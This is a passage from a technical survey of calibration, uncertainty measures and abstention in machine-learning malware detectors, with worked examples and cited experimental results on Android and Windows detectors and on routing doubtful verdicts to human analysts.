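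In such a detector, the correction also keeps the files in the same order, so a wrong verdict that scored higher than a correct one still does afterwards. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on systems that can abstain, Rabanser (2025) makes the general point that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

### Overconfident and underconfident networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network of 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3%. Most of the networks they tested on images and text had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, but they did not claim to have shown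 the cause. At one stage of training, the ResNet's error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse, as measured by negative log-likelihood on test images.

They also tried a more flexible correction that multiplies the logits by a matrix. On the same ResNet, it raised the ECE to 25.5% because its many parameters fitted noise in the small validation set.

Whether a modern network is overconfident depends on the network and the data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tests six image networks on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs in 1,000 categories, and classes three of them as current-generation. Those three were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016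 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

On four sets of medical images, however, Hekler and colleagues found the older pattern, in which calibration error rises with classification error. They suggest that the networks are well calibrated on ImageNet because they were trained extensively on similar pictures, not because of their design. Malware detection is more like the medical sets than ImageNet, since it also has few categories of uneven size, so a security team can't assume that a newer network will be underconfident rather than overconfident.

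*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found that seven recent models that build 3D scenes from images were overconfident, most of all where their confidence was highest. A correction formula with two constants for each model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence across a dataset, but it was not right for single scenes because errors spread more widely in some scenes than in others. The researchers could not predict how widely without labels from the scene. These models are not classifiers, but a temperature chosen for a whole validation set has the same limitation when applied to one unusual file.

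### Calibration within classes and subgroups

A detector can be calibrated overall and badly calibrated for the verdicts that matter most. Suppose 10,000 verdicts all have a confidence of 0.95:

| Verdict | Number | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,000 | 8,900 | 98.9% |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The calibration error is zero, but an analyst who relies on the 0.95 confidence for an alarm will be wrong four times in ten. Benign files outnumber malicious ones, so slight underconfidence in benign verdicts offsets large overconfidence in malicious verdicts.

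Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, found a difference of this kind in Android malware detectors. They built four deep-learning detectors in six versions each, one unmodified and five with some method for improving the scores. The training data came from Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from before 2013. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus scanners had flagged it.

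On held-out apps from the same collection, the unmodified version of the DeepDrebin detector had an accuracy of 99.28% and an ECE of only 0.006. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.100 across all apps but 0.329 when Li and colleagues weighted the two classes equally. Given the class sizes, it was roughly 0.03 for benign apps and 0.63 for malicious ones. Part of this difference comes from accuracy, since the detector missed 3.9% of the malicious apps and flagged 0.3% of the benign ones. But temperature scaling cut the equal-weight figure to 0.109 without changing any verdicts, so much of the difference came from excessive confidence in the mistakes.

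Developers can fit a separate correction for each class. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) mentions a variant of temperature scaling with one temperature per class. A correction for each class does not help with groups inside a class, such as packed files. In the earlier example, 99 of the 198 files labelled malicious were malicious. If the detector had scored all of them 0.5, it would have been calibrated on the 198 files overall. But that score would have been too low for the packed files, of which 45 out of 60 were malicious, and too high for the files from the supplier whose installers often set off the detector, of which only one out of 20 was malicious.

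Multicalibration responds to this by requiring calibration within every group on a list. For each group G and each score v, the share of malicious files among members of G scored v must be close to v. Suppose the team lists three groups (all files, packed files and the supplier's files) and decides not to correct any set of fewer than ten. A program then looks for sets of files that share a group and a score and whose share of malware is far from that score, and resets the score to the observed share:

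- The 60 packed files move from 0.5 to 0.75.
- The supplier's 17 unpacked files are still at 0.5, but none of them was malicious, so they move to 0.
- Of the 121 files left at 0.5, 54 were malicious, so they move to 0.45.

Each reset reduces the average squared difference between scores and outcomes by the square of the gap times the set's share of all the files. That average can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop, here after the third reset. The three packed files from the supplier end with a score of 0.75, although only one was malicious, because three files are too few to correct.

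Multicalibration gives the analyst little information about a file that resembles those three. Its guarantee covers averages over the listed groups, for new files drawn from the same distribution as the team's labelled files. As with Dawid's check, two teams that listed different groups could give this file different scores and both pass, so multicalibration does not determine a unique probability for a single file.

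### Ambiguous files and unfamiliar files

A score of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the training set contains 100 identical copies of a remote-administration tool, 50 from IT departments and 50 from intruders. A detector that reads only the file should score it 0.5, and another thousand copies in the same proportions would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the file belongs to a malware family that appeared last week. The detector may score it 0.5 because the training set had nothing like it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which a few hundred labelled samples could resolve.

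For the remote-administration tool, the analyst should look outside the file to find out who installed the tool. For the new family, a malware specialist should examine the file and add its label to the training set. The boundary between the two cases depends on the detector's inputs. If engineers gave it the name of the account that ran the installer, some of the ambiguity about the tool would disappear.

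Calibration is also harder when the correct label is ambiguous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes that standard corrections, including temperature scaling, assume each validation example has one right label. It proposes calibrating to the distribution of labels from different annotators instead. In SOC data, the labels for failed attacks and benign triggers are ambiguous in the same way.

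### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

One network's score cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but comparing the scores of several networks can come closer. To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the scores. If the training set has many files similar to the one being scored, the networks have little room to differ on it. With few such files, networks with very different weights can fit the training data equally well and may disagree about the new file.

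Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, each run of the same file passes through a slightly different network and gives a slightly different score. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages predictions over all the weights that are plausible given the data. Only one network has to be trained, but each file must be run ten or more times.

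Entropy measures the uncertainty in a score. For two categories and a score p, in bits, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. If M models give a file the scores p₁ to p_M, with mean p̄, the total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pᵢ) + I.

The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual models and serves as a measure of ambiguity. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the verdict and the choice of model. It grows as the models disagree and serves as a measure of lack of knowledge. The table applies the formula to four files:

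| Scores from four models | Mean | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The first two files have the same mean score and the same total entropy, so an analyst who saw only the mean could not tell them apart. All four models give the first file an ambiguous score. They all give the second a confident score but split evenly on its label, so two of them must be wrong.

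The last row could be a harmless file, or it could be new malware that all four models miss because they share a design and a training set. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

When Li and colleagues tested four detectors on apps from the training collection, methods that needed more computation did not always score better. With the two classes weighted equally, DeepDrebin's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.094 with dropout, 0.109 with temperature scaling and 0.211 with an ensemble of ten networks. On DeepDroid, another of the detectors, the ensemble did better than both other methods.

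### Detection at very low false positive rates

Axelsson's argument implies that a detector needs a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 when attacks are rare. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ensembles help at such low false positive rates. The detectors were static, meaning that they examined Windows files without running them. The larger of the two datasets, from the security company Sophos, had about 4.2 million test files.

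Nguyen and colleagues first corrected a common mistake. Earlier studies had used the test set itself to pick the threshold that gave the desired false positive rate, which is impossible in practice because future files aren't available in advance. When they chose the threshold on a separate validation set instead, the detection rate for a given false positive rate could differ by more than 30% from the figure the usual method gave.

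In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a single neural network detected 69% of the malware on average at a target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and an ensemble of five detected 80%. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alarms would be real at that rate. Using expected entropy and mutual information to adjust each file's score raised detection only from 80.2% to 80.5%. They report that such adjustments gave statistically significant improvements across their tests, but at this setting nearly all of the gain came from averaging five networks. An ensemble of five decision-tree models detected only about 10% of the malware in the same files, so averaging did not make up for a weaker detector.

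The uncertainty measures were more useful for finding files that a person should review. Misclassified files tended to have higher uncertainty. On the other dataset, whose test files all appeared later than its training files, 363 of the 200,000 test files came from malware families absent from training. Two of the three kinds of model gave these files noticeably higher uncertainty than files from known families. The third, a simple logistic regression, mostly did not, probably because its versions can't differ much in their predictions.

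New families are so rare, though, that the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose the most uncertain 5% of the test files contained 80% of the new-family files. An analyst who reviewed that 5% would find about 290 new-family files among 10,000, or one in 34.

### What happens when the data shift

Developers choose a temperature and evaluate an ensemble on data similar to the training data. In a large 2019 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the data change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) summarises the result as a decline in both accuracy and calibration. A detector's confidence therefore becomes less reliable as its mistakes become more common. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Ovadia and colleagues also found that enlarging an ensemble beyond five networks brings diminishing returns.

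Later results for images are more mixed. Minderer and colleagues found that the best networks of 2021 held their calibration better under shift than older ones. Hekler and colleagues then tested networks on photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the damage increased. The newer ones also lost accuracy, but their calibration error fell because they had started out underconfident and shift raises confidence relative to accuracy.

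Temperature scaling could then make calibration worse. Compared with no correction, it raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.018 at the second-worst level of damage and by 0.034 at the worst, possibly because it had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the shift.

The Android detectors did much worse. Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on Drebin on apps from another source, VirusShare. The unmodified DeepDrebin fell from 99% accuracy to 64%, and its ECE rose from 0.006 to 0.359. With temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.363. The best version reached 83% accuracy with an ECE of 0.210. It used variational Bayesian inference, which replaces each weight with a range of plausible values and samples from it. The shift was extreme, because 97% of the VirusShare apps were malicious, compared with 12% in Drebin. A change in the base rate upsets calibration even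 if the apps themselves resemble the training apps.

Many of the unmodified detectors' verdicts on these apps had an entropy of zero. Setting aside the uncertain verdicts made little difference to accuracy because so many wrong verdicts did not count as uncertain. Ensembles helped three of the four detectors somewhat, especially on low-entropy verdicts.

In a second test, Li and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. Accuracy fell and the calibration measures worsened. Ensembles improved accuracy for the first few months, but the advantage then faded. All but two of the detectors still gave most apps low-entropy verdicts, so an analyst would have seen little sign of the decline in the scores. One of the two exceptions gave high-entropy verdicts to some malware it detected correctly, so a team that discarded uncertain verdicts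 would have lost those detections.

A newer test on Windows files supports ensembles more strongly. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) trained detectors on a general collection of files and tested them on a collection of mostly packed malware. They used ensemble uncertainty within a conformal method, which compares a new file with known examples of its predicted class. The rate of wrongly accepted predictions was 16%, compared with 22.8% when the method used a single model's probability, but many errors were still accepted.

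Expected entropy and the entropy of the mean score worked best in that test, although in theory mutual information should be the measure that picks out unfamiliar files. Li and colleagues likewise found that entropy rose and fell closely with two measures of disagreement between models. The split between ambiguity and lack of knowledge is mathematically exact, but an analyst cannot reliably infer from a high value of one part which kind of problem a file has.

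None of these methods worked against a deliberate attack. Li and colleagues altered 1,100 malicious apps to fool a substitute network they had trained, then ran the apps through the real detectors. Under the stronger of two attacks, all six versions of DeepDrebin and all six of a second detector, MultimodalNN, missed every app, with an ECE of 0.98 or more. The detectors labelled the malware benign with almost complete confidence, and ten networks in an ensemble agreed. DeepDroid reads the sequence of instructions in an app, which the attack had not targeted, and even its unmodified version caught 85% of the apps. An analyst might therefore have detected the attack by comparing detectors that read different parts of a file, but not by comparing copies of the same detector.

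## Ranking predictions by reliability and sending the doubtful ones to people

Once each verdict has a reliability score, a security team can let the detector decide the files with high scores and send the rest to an analyst. The score can be a network's confidence, the agreement among several networks, or a measure of how closely a file resembles the training data. Researchers call such a system a selective classifier. It has a classifier h, which gives file x the verdict h(x), and a scoring function g, which gives that verdict the reliability score g(x). The team picks a threshold t. The system keeps its verdict when g(x) is at least t; otherwise, it abstains and refers the file to an analyst.

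Coverage is the share of files on which the detector keeps its verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. If a detector keeps 900 of 1,000 verdicts and 18 of the 900 are wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective risk if the detector is wrong most often on the files with the lowest scores.

### When a review is worth its cost

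C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition, published papers in 1957 and 1970 that derived a rule for choosing the threshold. If the analyst always finds the right answer, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of the error. Suppose a missed attack costs an organisation 1,000 and a review costs 5. If the detector labels a file benign and the chance that this verdict is wrong is q, keeping the verdict has an expected cost of 1,000q. The team should therefore refer the file to an analyst when 1,000q is more than 5, or q is above 0.5%.

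Malicious verdicts need a different threshold. If wrongly quarantining a harmless file costs 50, a review is worthwhile only when the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A team whose detector estimates the probability that each file is malicious would then refer every file between 0.5% and 90% for review. Referring only files near 50% would leave many benign verdicts unreviewed even though they are worth checking.

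The rule doesn't imply that analysts should check most benign verdicts. In the worked example, one of 9,802 benign verdicts was wrong, so the expected cost of accepting one was about 0.10 on average. Reviewing all of them would cost about 49,000 to prevent a single loss of 1,000. Analysts' mistakes raise the threshold. If they miss one in five of the attacks they review, a referral prevents an expected loss of only 800q, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.625%.

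Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the detector gives a group of benign verdicts a 0.3% chance of being wrong, but 0.9% of them are wrong. The system accepts them without review, at an expected cost of 9 each, when a review would cost only 5. Detecting such an error takes a lot of labelled data. If 5 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, which is exactly the 0.5% threshold, the result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%.

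### Filling a fixed number of reviews

Many teams decide how many predictions to refer based on how many they can review. A team with time for 100 files a day can refer the 100 with the lowest reliability scores. This only requires the scores to rank the files correctly. If every score were off by the same amount, the analysts would still receive the same 100 files.

A quota also changes the cost of a review. Suppose 300 benign verdicts a day exceed Chow's 0.5% threshold, and the hundredth most doubtful has a 2% chance of being wrong. Reviewing another file in its place means an expected loss of 20, so a slot in the queue is worth 20 even though the analyst's time costs 5. On a quiet day, a slot might be worth only 5. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on referring cases to busy experts, likewise treats the cost of a referral as dependent on the state of the queue when capacity is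 limited, and it includes the cost of keeping a case waiting.

An analyst should sometimes review a less doubtful prediction first, because an error in it would do more harm. With the costs above, a malicious verdict with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 5, while a benign verdict with a 1% chance has an expected cost of 10, so the benign verdict should go first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, what the reviewer could do about it and the cost of checking. The paper compared this ranking with a ranking by risk alone on answers from language models. With time to review 20% of the answers, the two rankings gave nearly equal exposure to wrong answers but caught different errors. The four-factor ranking did better on a second measure, although its advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions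 about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

### The risk-coverage curve

To judge a ranking without fixing a quota in advance, researchers sort the test predictions from most to least confident and compute the selective risk at every level of coverage, which gives a risk-coverage curve. The table shows this calculation for ten predictions, two of them wrong, under three sets of scores.

| Predictions kept | Risk with errors at ranks 9 and 10 | Risk with errors at ranks 1 and 6 | Risk with ten equal scores |
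|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 20% |
| 7 | 0% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 11% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average (AURC) | 0.031 | 0.357 | 0.200 |

The average of a column is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. If e_k is 1 when the prediction at rank k is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

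AURC = (1/n) Σ_j (e_1 + … + e_j) / j,

where j runs from 1 to n. A lower area is better. Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because the errors enter the count at high coverage. Researchers therefore subtract the area of the perfect ranking and call the difference the excess area, or E-AURC. It is 0 in the first case, 0.326 in the second and 0.169 in the third.

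An error at the top of the ranking increases the area most because it stays among the kept predictions at every coverage level. Among ten predictions, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the area and an error at rank 10 adds 0.01. This weighting suits a team that reviews only doubtful files, since nobody would look at the error at rank 1. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, point out that the excess area still depends partly on how many errors the classifier makes, so they report it next to F1.

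If the ten equal scores in the last column were all 0.8, they would be perfectly calibrated, but the team couldn't use them to choose which two predictions to check. If the eight correct predictions instead scored 0.60 and the two wrong ones 0.59, the scores would be badly calibrated, since every prediction scored 0.60 would be right and every one scored 0.59 would be wrong. But a team with time for two reviews would find both errors by checking the predictions with the lowest scores.

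### Why a ranking falls short of a perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the selective-classification gap, which is the difference between the best possible accuracy at a given coverage and the accuracy a selective classifier reaches. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of all inputs, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to *a*, and *a*/*c* at a higher coverage *c*. With 80% overall accuracy and 90% coverage, the limit is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The ranking with errors at ranks 1 and 6 gets seven of nine right at that coverage, or 78%, so its gap is 11 points. At 50% coverage, its gap is 20 points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess area.

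Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Source of the gap | Example in malware detection | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | Both IT staff and intruders use identical copies of a tool | Repeated labels, training methods that tolerate noise |
| A model that is too simple | The detector cannot represent the pattern that separates two kinds of file | A larger network |
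| Ranking error | Verdicts that are often wrong score higher than verdicts that are usually right | A score that uses more information |
| A small test sample | Chance affects the threshold and the measured accuracy | More labelled validation data |
| Imperfect training and shift | Training stopped short of the best weights, or the malware changed | Better optimisation, training for shifted data |

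The ranking error at a given coverage is the average chance of being correct among the verdicts the system should have kept, minus the average among those it did keep. Suppose five verdicts each have a 99% chance of being right, five others each have a 70% chance, and the system may keep five. If its scores lead it to keep three from the first group and two from the second, the average is 87.4% instead of 99%, so the ranking error is 11.6 percentage points.

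Recalibration can't reduce this error if it preserves the order of the scores, as temperature scaling does in a detector with two categories. A system that keeps the 900 verdicts with the highest scores will keep the same 900 after recalibration, so the gap stays the same. Recalibration that gives one value to a whole range of scores can make the ranking worse, because the system can no longer order the verdicts within that range.

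With more than two categories, temperature scaling can change the order of predictions by confidence. Suppose a classifier of malware families has logits of 3, 2 and −5 for one file, and 3, 1.2 and 1.2 for another. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 0.73 for the first file and 0.75 for the second. At a temperature of 2, the figures are 0.62 and 0.55, so the first file now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot say the gains from such reordering are small. In their tests with three image networks, temperature scaling reduced calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most.

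Multicalibration, which corrects scores group by group, can reorder files from different groups. In the earlier example, it moved packed files above the supplier's files even though all had started at 0.5. Rabanser and Papernot draw on work by Gollakota and colleagues to turn this into a test, in which developers train a second model to predict whether each of the detector's verdicts will be right. If the second model picks out the mistakes better than the detector's own confidence does, the detector's ranking can be improved, and the developers could use the second model's prediction as the reliability score.

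The five terms interact, since a larger network may both fit the data better and rank its verdicts better, and their sum is only an upper limit on the gap. The analysis also counts every mistake equally, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that weighting mistakes differently would require a more general version. For a team that loses 20 times as much from a missed attack as from a false alarm, a small gap could still hide the more expensive errors. As Rabanser and Papernot distorted test images more severely, the gap grew, so abstention became less effective as the data moved away from the training set.

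### Testing detectors in time order

Tests of malware detectors have to reproduce that movement. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three conditions set by TESSERACT, a testing framework from Pendlebury and colleagues (2019). Every training file must be older than every test file. All test files must come from the same time window, because otherwise a detector could tell old malware from new harmless apps by their age. The share of malware in the test must also be realistic. The VirusShare test by Li and colleagues fails this third condition because 97% of its apps were malicious, so its very high calibration errors probably overstate those a team would see in ordinary use.

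TESSERACT also introduced a summary measure called Area Under Time (AUT). If P₁ to P_N are a detector's results in N successive months, then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_k (P_k + P_{k+1}) / 2,

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 over three months has an AUT of 0.7. So does one that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. AUT measures average performance over time, and a team needs a separate measure, such as the monthly change in F1, to see whether a detector is getting worse.

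### A detector that learns when to abstain

McFadden and colleagues built abstention into the training of their Android malware detector, DRMD. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself based on the rewards it gets. For each app, DRMD can choose "harmless", "malicious" or "reject". It treats each app as a separate decision, so the order of the apps doesn't affect the reward.

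DRMD receives a positive reward for a correct label and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Both are ten times larger for malware, because malware makes up about 10% of the data, and both grow with the app's date, to favour recent apps. For a malicious app with a date factor of 1, DRMD gains 10 for the right label and loses 10 for the wrong one. The reward for rejecting an app depends on the label DRMD would otherwise have chosen. Apart from a small fixed penalty, DRMD loses 100 for rejecting the app if that label was right and gains 1 if it was wrong. Under Chow's rule, the penalty for rejection is the same in both cases. DRMD's designers chose its rewards rather than deriving them from any organisation's costs, and these choices strongly affect its behaviour. When McFadden and colleagues added the reject option without its own reward, the program never used it.

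With the full reward and no retraining, DRMD had a higher AUT than the best competing detector in 11 of 12 settings, by 18.7 points on average. The competitors rejected the same average number of apps. But the margin varied widely. On the newer of two datasets, DRMD scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.0 points higher with the 10,000 features that most Android studies use, and 40 to 43 points higher with a set of 379 features. It rejected 556 to 655 apps a month with the smaller set, compared with 45 to 80 with the larger one. McFadden and colleagues ran each setting only once.

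### Sixteen scores on 30 months of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues compared DRMD with nine other Android malware detectors. Their framework, AURORA, tests how well a detector's scores separate its mistakes from its correct verdicts and whether that ability lasts. Some of the ten detectors, including HCC and CADE, have two scores for the same verdicts, the network's confidence and a score designed for that detector. The researchers also tested four versions of Transcendent, a conformal method, which compares each file with known examples of its predicted class. The results below include one of these, the cross-conformal version. In total, they tested 16 scoring set-ups.

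The main dataset, Hypercube, had 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine harmless apps for each malicious one. An app counted as malware if at least two of the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal, a file-checking service, flagged it. The detectors were first trained on the apps from 2021. After each later month, they were retrained using labels for 400 apps, chosen mostly because the predictions for them were doubtful. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, averaged over five training runs.

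At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues also set the abstention threshold that would have referred an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This requires no labels, so a team could do it in practice. The table shows the results for seven of the 16 set-ups. "Errors caught" is the share of a month's errors that fall among its 400 most doubtful apps. Choosing 400 apps at random would catch 11.7% of errors on average.

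| Detector and score | F1 on all apps | E-AURC | Errors caught | Change in F1 on kept apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, confidence | 43.5% | 0.054 | 30.6% | +0.1 points |
| DeepDrebin, confidence | 38.5% | 0.045 | 30.3% | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (cross-conformal) | 38.4% | 0.047 | 26.7% | +7.0 |
| HCC, confidence | 39.1% | 0.054 | 27.4% | −13.3 |
| HCC, its own score | 39.1% | 0.071 | 17.2% | +4.1 |
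| CADE, confidence | 38.3% | 0.070 | 21.4% | −35.5 |
| CADE, distance score | 38.3% | 0.082 | 18.0% | +4.2 |

DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin had the lowest excess area and so the most reliable ranking. The detector with the highest F1 also did not have the most reliable ranking when the detectors received only 50, 100 or 200 labels a month. At the typical error rate of 8.1%, ordering predictions at random would give an excess area of about 0.078. DeepDrebin's confidence reduced this by roughly two-fifths, and CADE's distance score did not reduce it.

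With every score, fewer than a third of a month's errors were among the 400 most doubtful apps. In a month with 3,400 apps and 275 errors, analysts using the best score would review about 84 of the errors, leaving 191 among the 3,000 apps that the system keeps. About one in five of the verdicts they review would be wrong, compared with one in 12 overall. Analysts would find more errors than if they reviewed 400 apps at random, but the error rate among the kept apps would fall only from 8.1% to 6.4%.

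CADE's distance score was least reliable where its confidence was highest. The score is based on how close an app is to the centre of a known class, with closer apps considered safer to classify. Among the 1% of apps with the highest confidence, 16.8% of the verdicts were wrong, twice the overall rate. The error rate among kept apps stayed above average until the system kept about 35% of all apps. New malware that resembles ordinary apps could produce this pattern, though Herzog and colleagues don't establish the cause. DRMD had a similar but smaller problem, with 13.0% of verdicts wrong in its most confident 1%.

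### When abstention lowers F1

For nine of the 16 set-ups, F1 was lower on the kept apps than on all apps. F1 can fall while the error rate improves, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that abstention made the detectors worse. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It detects 40 of the malicious apps and makes 90 errors in total. It then refers 117 of the 1,000 apps to people, including 27 of the errors and 25 of the detected malicious apps. The error rate falls from 9% on all apps to 7.1% on the kept apps, but F1 also falls, from 0.47 to 0.32.

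| | All apps, no abstention | Kept apps only | All apps, after a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Malware missed | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Error rate | 9.0% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

F1 falls on the kept apps because most of the system's correct detections were also doubtful, so it referred them to an analyst. If the analyst judges every referred app correctly, the whole process finds 55 malicious apps instead of 40. Herzog and colleagues state that their figure for kept apps does not estimate the results after analysts' review. That figure matters most to a team that can't review the referred apps promptly and has to rely on the rest.

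HCC's own score raised F1 on the kept apps, while HCC's confidence lowered it, even though both were applied to the same verdicts and confidence ranks errors better on both measures in the table. A score that marks doubtful detections will send people some real malware that the detector had caught, which removes those correct detections from the kept apps. This can't happen with a score that marks only doubtful benign verdicts. The excess area and the share of errors caught count missed malware and false alarms alike, so neither can be used to predict this effect.

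Abstention improved all four Transcendent set-ups by 6.0 to 7.0 points. DeepDrebin with the cross-conformal version had the highest F1 on kept apps, 45.4%. Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's usual way of setting thresholds, which needs labelled data, so the result applies to Transcendent's scores, not the complete original method.

Meeting the quota of 400 referrals a month was also difficult. Thirteen set-ups referred too few apps on average, and the shortfall grew for 12 of them. CADE with confidence referred 23.6% of all apps, about twice the quota. In some months it kept fewer than 20 apps and referred the rest, and Herzog and colleagues left those months out, so its loss of 35.5 points partly reflects a threshold that had stopped working.

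### How the scores changed over time

All the detectors got worse on Hypercube, losing between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month despite monthly retraining. To check whether the rankings also got worse, Herzog and colleagues computed the chance that a wrong verdict has a lower reliability score than a right one, which is 50% for random scores. This chance fell for 13 of the 16 set-ups. With HCC's own score, it fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six, while with HCC's confidence it stayed at about 65%.

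Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older datasets, with different results. On APIGraph and Transcendent, the same method, either DeepDrebin or its conformal version, led on both F1 and excess area, and F1 changed little over time. On AndroZoo, different methods again led on the two measures. With 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 there rose by 1.8 points a month while its ranking fell from 76% to 46%, worse than random, so a team that monitored only F1 would have thought the detector was improving.

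The comparison is also limited to Android apps described by one kind of feature, and it assumes that analysts label the chosen apps immediately and correctly. Some detectors, including HCC, ran in adapted versions, and their update procedures differed. Herzog and colleagues don't claim that the differences between methods are statistically significant.

Herzog and colleagues' results for DRMD also differ from those of its developers, McFadden and colleagues. On the Hypercube data with 400 labels a month, the developers report an AUT of 77.4 for F1, which rose to 86.0 when DRMD rejected 400 apps a month. Herzog and colleagues found a mean F1 of 43.5% and almost no gain from abstention. The developers tested only on apps from 2022 and 2023, and they labeled an app malware if at least four scanners, instead of two, flagged it. The two studies also retrained DRMD differently. Neither study shows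 how much each difference contributed, but a team with doubtful labels shouldn't expect the higher figures.

### Comparing the machine with the available analysts

Chow's rule uses how likely the detector is to be wrong but assumes every analyst is equally able to find the answer. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also estimates how likely a person is to be right about the same case. The system keeps its verdict if it is more likely to be right than every available analyst, and otherwise refers the case to the analyst most likely to be right.

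The most doubtful case is then not always the best one to refer. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one of three files, and the system estimates these chances of a correct verdict:

| | Detector | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| File 2 | 80% | 96% | 70% |
| File 3 | 60% | 65% | 55% |

The detector's confidence is lowest for File 3, but Ana would add only five points there and Ben would do worse than the detector. Ana is the best choice for every file, so a rule that considers each file separately would send her all three. If the system goes through the list in order and gives her File 1, the best remaining option for File 2 is the detector, and the expected number of correct verdicts is 2.35. Giving File 1 to Ben and File 2 to Ana raises that number to 2.46. The system has to consider the whole batch together to find this assignment.

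*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tests a method of this kind, called DeCCaF, on fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. Training the second model requires only one analyst's decision on each past case, which an ordinary alert queue provides. A solver then assigns each batch of alerts to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

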